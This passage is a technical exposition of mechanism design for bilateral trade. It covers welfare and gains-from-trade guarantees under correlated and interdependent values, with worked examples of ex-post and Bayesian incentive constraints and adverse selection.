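Dobzinski and Shaulker also proved that no mechanism with a dominant strategy for only one trader can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) under correlation. A deterministic, ex-post IR mechanism that gives both traders only Bayesian incentives can guarantee at most about 74%. They leave open how much of the remaining range is attainable.

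Offers by the seller still guarantee nothing, because a seller who asks too much keeps an object that may be worth very little to him.

The table summarises the worst-case results that Babaioff and colleagues report for correlated values. The BIC mechanisms satisfy interim IR. Under the DSIC mechanisms, neither trader loses on average over the mechanism's lottery, at any value profile.

| Incentives | Budget | Guaranteed share of welfare | Guaranteed share of gains from trade |
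|---|---|---|---|
| BIC | No deficit | At least 63% | Unknown |
| BIC | Exact balance | At least 63% | None |
| DSIC | No deficit | None | None |
| DSIC | Exact balance | None | None |

When values are correlated, a DSIC mechanism that burns money can outperform every posted price by an arbitrarily large factor. Babaioff and colleagues construct correlated priors for which such a mechanism leaves the traders with more than an eighth of the first-best welfare, while every posted price achieves an arbitrarily small share. With independent values, the welfare advantage is at most about 36%.

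The construction uses a series of value ranges, each vastly larger than the one before (1,000 times as large if there are ten ranges). The probability of a sale depends only on how many ranges lie between the seller's value and the buyer's, not on how large those ranges are. Sales that span more ranges need to be only slightly more likely than sales that span fewer, so the mechanism can arrange each of them with a probability above one half.

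If there are many more ranges and each is only moderately larger than the last, these small increases add up until the required probability would exceed 1. One such prior uses a long series in which each number is 100 times the one before, and the seller's and buyer's values are always consecutive numbers in that series. With 10,000 pairs, no deficit-free DSIC mechanism achieves more than 6% of the first-best welfare, even if burned money counts as welfare.

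Even Bayesian incentives don't guarantee a fixed share of the gains from trade if the budget balances exactly. Babaioff and colleagues attribute this result to an unpublished 2024 manuscript by Aviad Rubinstein and Kangning Wang. It is consistent with the full efficiency that side bets achieve, because the budget conditions differ. Crémer and McLean's bets need a financier who accepts deficits at some profiles, and Kosenok and Severinov's exactly balanced bets need a form of identifiability that never holds for two traders with equally many types.

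With correlated values, it is still unknown whether a BIC mechanism that may burn money but never runs a deficit can guarantee a fixed share of the gains from trade. The method that settles the question for independent values, returning any surplus to the traders, does not work in this case.

### When one trader's information affects the other's value

Values are interdependent if each trader has a private signal and the object's value to a trader may depend on both signals. A trader's type is then his or her signal, and a trader who knows it may still be unsure what the object is worth.

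With interdependent values, ex-post incentive compatibility is weaker than DSIC because it requires honesty to be a best reply only when the other trader is honest. The seller's report affects the price the buyer pays, but his true signal affects how much the good is worth to her, so if he lies, she may have a reason to lie too.

Suppose s and b are now signals, independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The object is worth s + b/2 to the seller and b + s/2 to the buyer, so a sale is worthwhile when b exceeds s. In the generalised Groves mechanism that Galavotti and colleagues describe, the buyer pays 3s/2, which is what the object would be worth to her if her signal were just high enough for a sale. By the same rule, the seller receives 3b/2.

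If the seller is honest, the buyer gains b − s from a sale, so she wants to buy exactly when b exceeds s. Her report cannot change her price, so honesty is her best choice for every pair of signals. The same is true for the seller, so the mechanism is ex-post incentive compatible.

But it is not DSIC. If the seller's signal is 0.2 and he reports 0.6, an honest buyer with signal 0.7 pays 0.9 for an object worth 0.8 to her. She would do better to report a signal below 0.6 and avoid the sale.

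This mechanism also runs an average deficit of 1/4, three times the average gains from trade of 1/12. The integral formulas show that no BIC and interim IR mechanism can arrange these trades with a smaller average subsidy. In the uniform example with private values, the smallest average subsidy is only as large as the average gains from trade.

*Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) cites a theorem by Karsten Fieseler, Thomas Kittsteiner and Benny Moldovanu that extends Myerson and Satterthwaite's result. The theorem assumes that signals are independent and that each affects its owner's value more than the other trader's. Efficient trade under BIC, interim IR and exact balance is then possible only if there is a single price that every type of both traders would accept. In the example with signals between 0 and 1, no such price exists.

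Kunimoto and Zhang propose letting the designer settle payments after allocating the object. The traders report their signals, and whoever gets the object learns its value and reports again before the final payment. For many combinations of preferences, this makes efficient trade possible with BIC, interim IR, exact balance and no payment when there is no sale. They compare it to an employer who learns how good a worker is and then improves the contract. The method would not work for a painting whose value to its owner depends on what other people think of it.

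Interdependence can also make trade easier if one person's good news is bad news for the other. In an example from Galavotti and colleagues, partners care about mutually exclusive features of an asset. The partner who wins learns that the other's signal was lower, which raises the asset's value to the winner. With equal shares and the same signal distribution for both partners, efficient division is always possible under BIC, ex-post IR and exact balance, just as it is with private values. If good news for one partner is also good news for the other, efficient division can fail even if only interim IR is required.

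### When ex-post guarantees leave no trade

Dobzinski, Eden and colleagues (2025), in *Interdependent Bilateral Trade*, give an example in which ex-post incentive compatibility and ex-post IR together rule out all trade. Only the seller knows the object's quality x, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With illustrative numbers, suppose the object is worth 1,000x + 100 dollars to the seller and 10,000x dollars to the buyer. The buyer values it more than the seller does whenever x is above 1/90, so an efficient rule would arrange a sale about 99% of the time.

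If x is 0, the object is worth $100 to the seller and nothing to the buyer. Ex-post IR then rules out both a sale and any payment, because neither trader may lose. Incentive compatibility requires that the probability of a sale not rise with x, since a higher x makes the seller more reluctant to sell. The probability is zero when x is 0, so it must be zero for every x.

The seller therefore always keeps the object, which is worth $600 to him on average. First-best welfare is just over $5,000, so the outcome without trade achieves only 12% of it. If the object were worth more to the buyer, this share would fall towards zero.

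With BIC and interim IR, the designer can set a price of $1,100. The seller always accepts, so the buyer learns nothing about x from his acceptance. She expects the object to be worth $5,000 and therefore accepts too. Welfare is $5,000, more than 99.9% of the first best. However, the buyer loses money whenever x is below 0.11, and she can lose as much as $1,100.

Only the participation guarantee causes the problem in this example, though Dobzinski and colleagues present it as an argument against both ex-post conditions. The $1,100 price doesn't depend on any report, so the sale is ex-post incentive compatible and even DSIC. Because the buyer has no private information, BIC and ex-post incentive compatibility are the same condition for the seller. Trade is impossible as long as ex-post IR is required.

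Interim IR does not always make trade possible either. Suppose the object is worth only 1,500x dollars to the buyer. If the seller always sold, her expected value would be $750, which is less than the $1,100 he needs to accept at every quality. At a lower price, only sellers with lower-quality objects would accept, so her expected value would also fall and remain below the price. Nobody would trade. George Akerlof described this problem for used cars in 1970.

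### How much Bayesian incentives secure with interdependent values

Dobzinski and colleagues classify cases by how much each trader knows about their own value. They assume each value is the sum of a part that depends on the seller's signal and a part that depends on the buyer's. A trader is 30% informed if 30% of their average value comes from their own signal. Values are private when both traders are fully informed.

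If neither trader's signal affects their own value, the designer can guarantee half of the best possible welfare. When the buyer's average value is higher than the seller's, the designer sets a price between the two averages, which both traders accept. Otherwise, the designer leaves the object with the seller. But if one trader is fully informed and the other is uninformed, no BIC and interim IR mechanism guarantees any fixed share of the best possible welfare.

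Between these extremes, more information can reduce the guarantee. If the seller is uninformed, the designer can secure a share of welfare at least proportional to the part of her value that the buyer does not know. If the seller is fully informed, the guaranteed share rises roughly in proportion to how well informed the buyer is. A buyer who is 10% informed can limit the guarantee to at most 15% of welfare.

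If the buyer is fully informed and the seller is even slightly less than fully informed, no fixed share is possible. The buyer's willingness to trade suggests that her signal is high, which raises the object's value to the seller and makes him less willing to sell. A fully informed seller doesn't need to infer anything from her acceptance.

This kind of inference can eliminate trade at every posted price. Suppose the buyer's signal b and the seller's signal s are both uniform between 0 and 1, and the object is worth b + 2s to the buyer and s + 2b to the seller. At any price, buyers with signals above some cutoff B accept, and sellers with signals below some cutoff S accept. The buyer with signal B expects the object to be worth B + S, because the sellers who accept have an average signal of S/2. The seller with signal S expects it to be worth S + B + 1, because the buyers who accept have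 an average signal of (1 + B)/2. Trade would require a price that is at most B + S and at least B + S + 1, so no posted price works.

No trade occurs at any price in the example, but this doesn't rule out a welfare guarantee, since the object still has value if the seller keeps it. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that if every part of the values is linear in the signals, a posted price always secures some fixed share of the best possible welfare. If the parts are polynomials of degree up to k, a BIC mechanism can secure a share at least proportional to 1/k². For some such values, no BIC mechanism can secure a share larger than a constant times 1/k.
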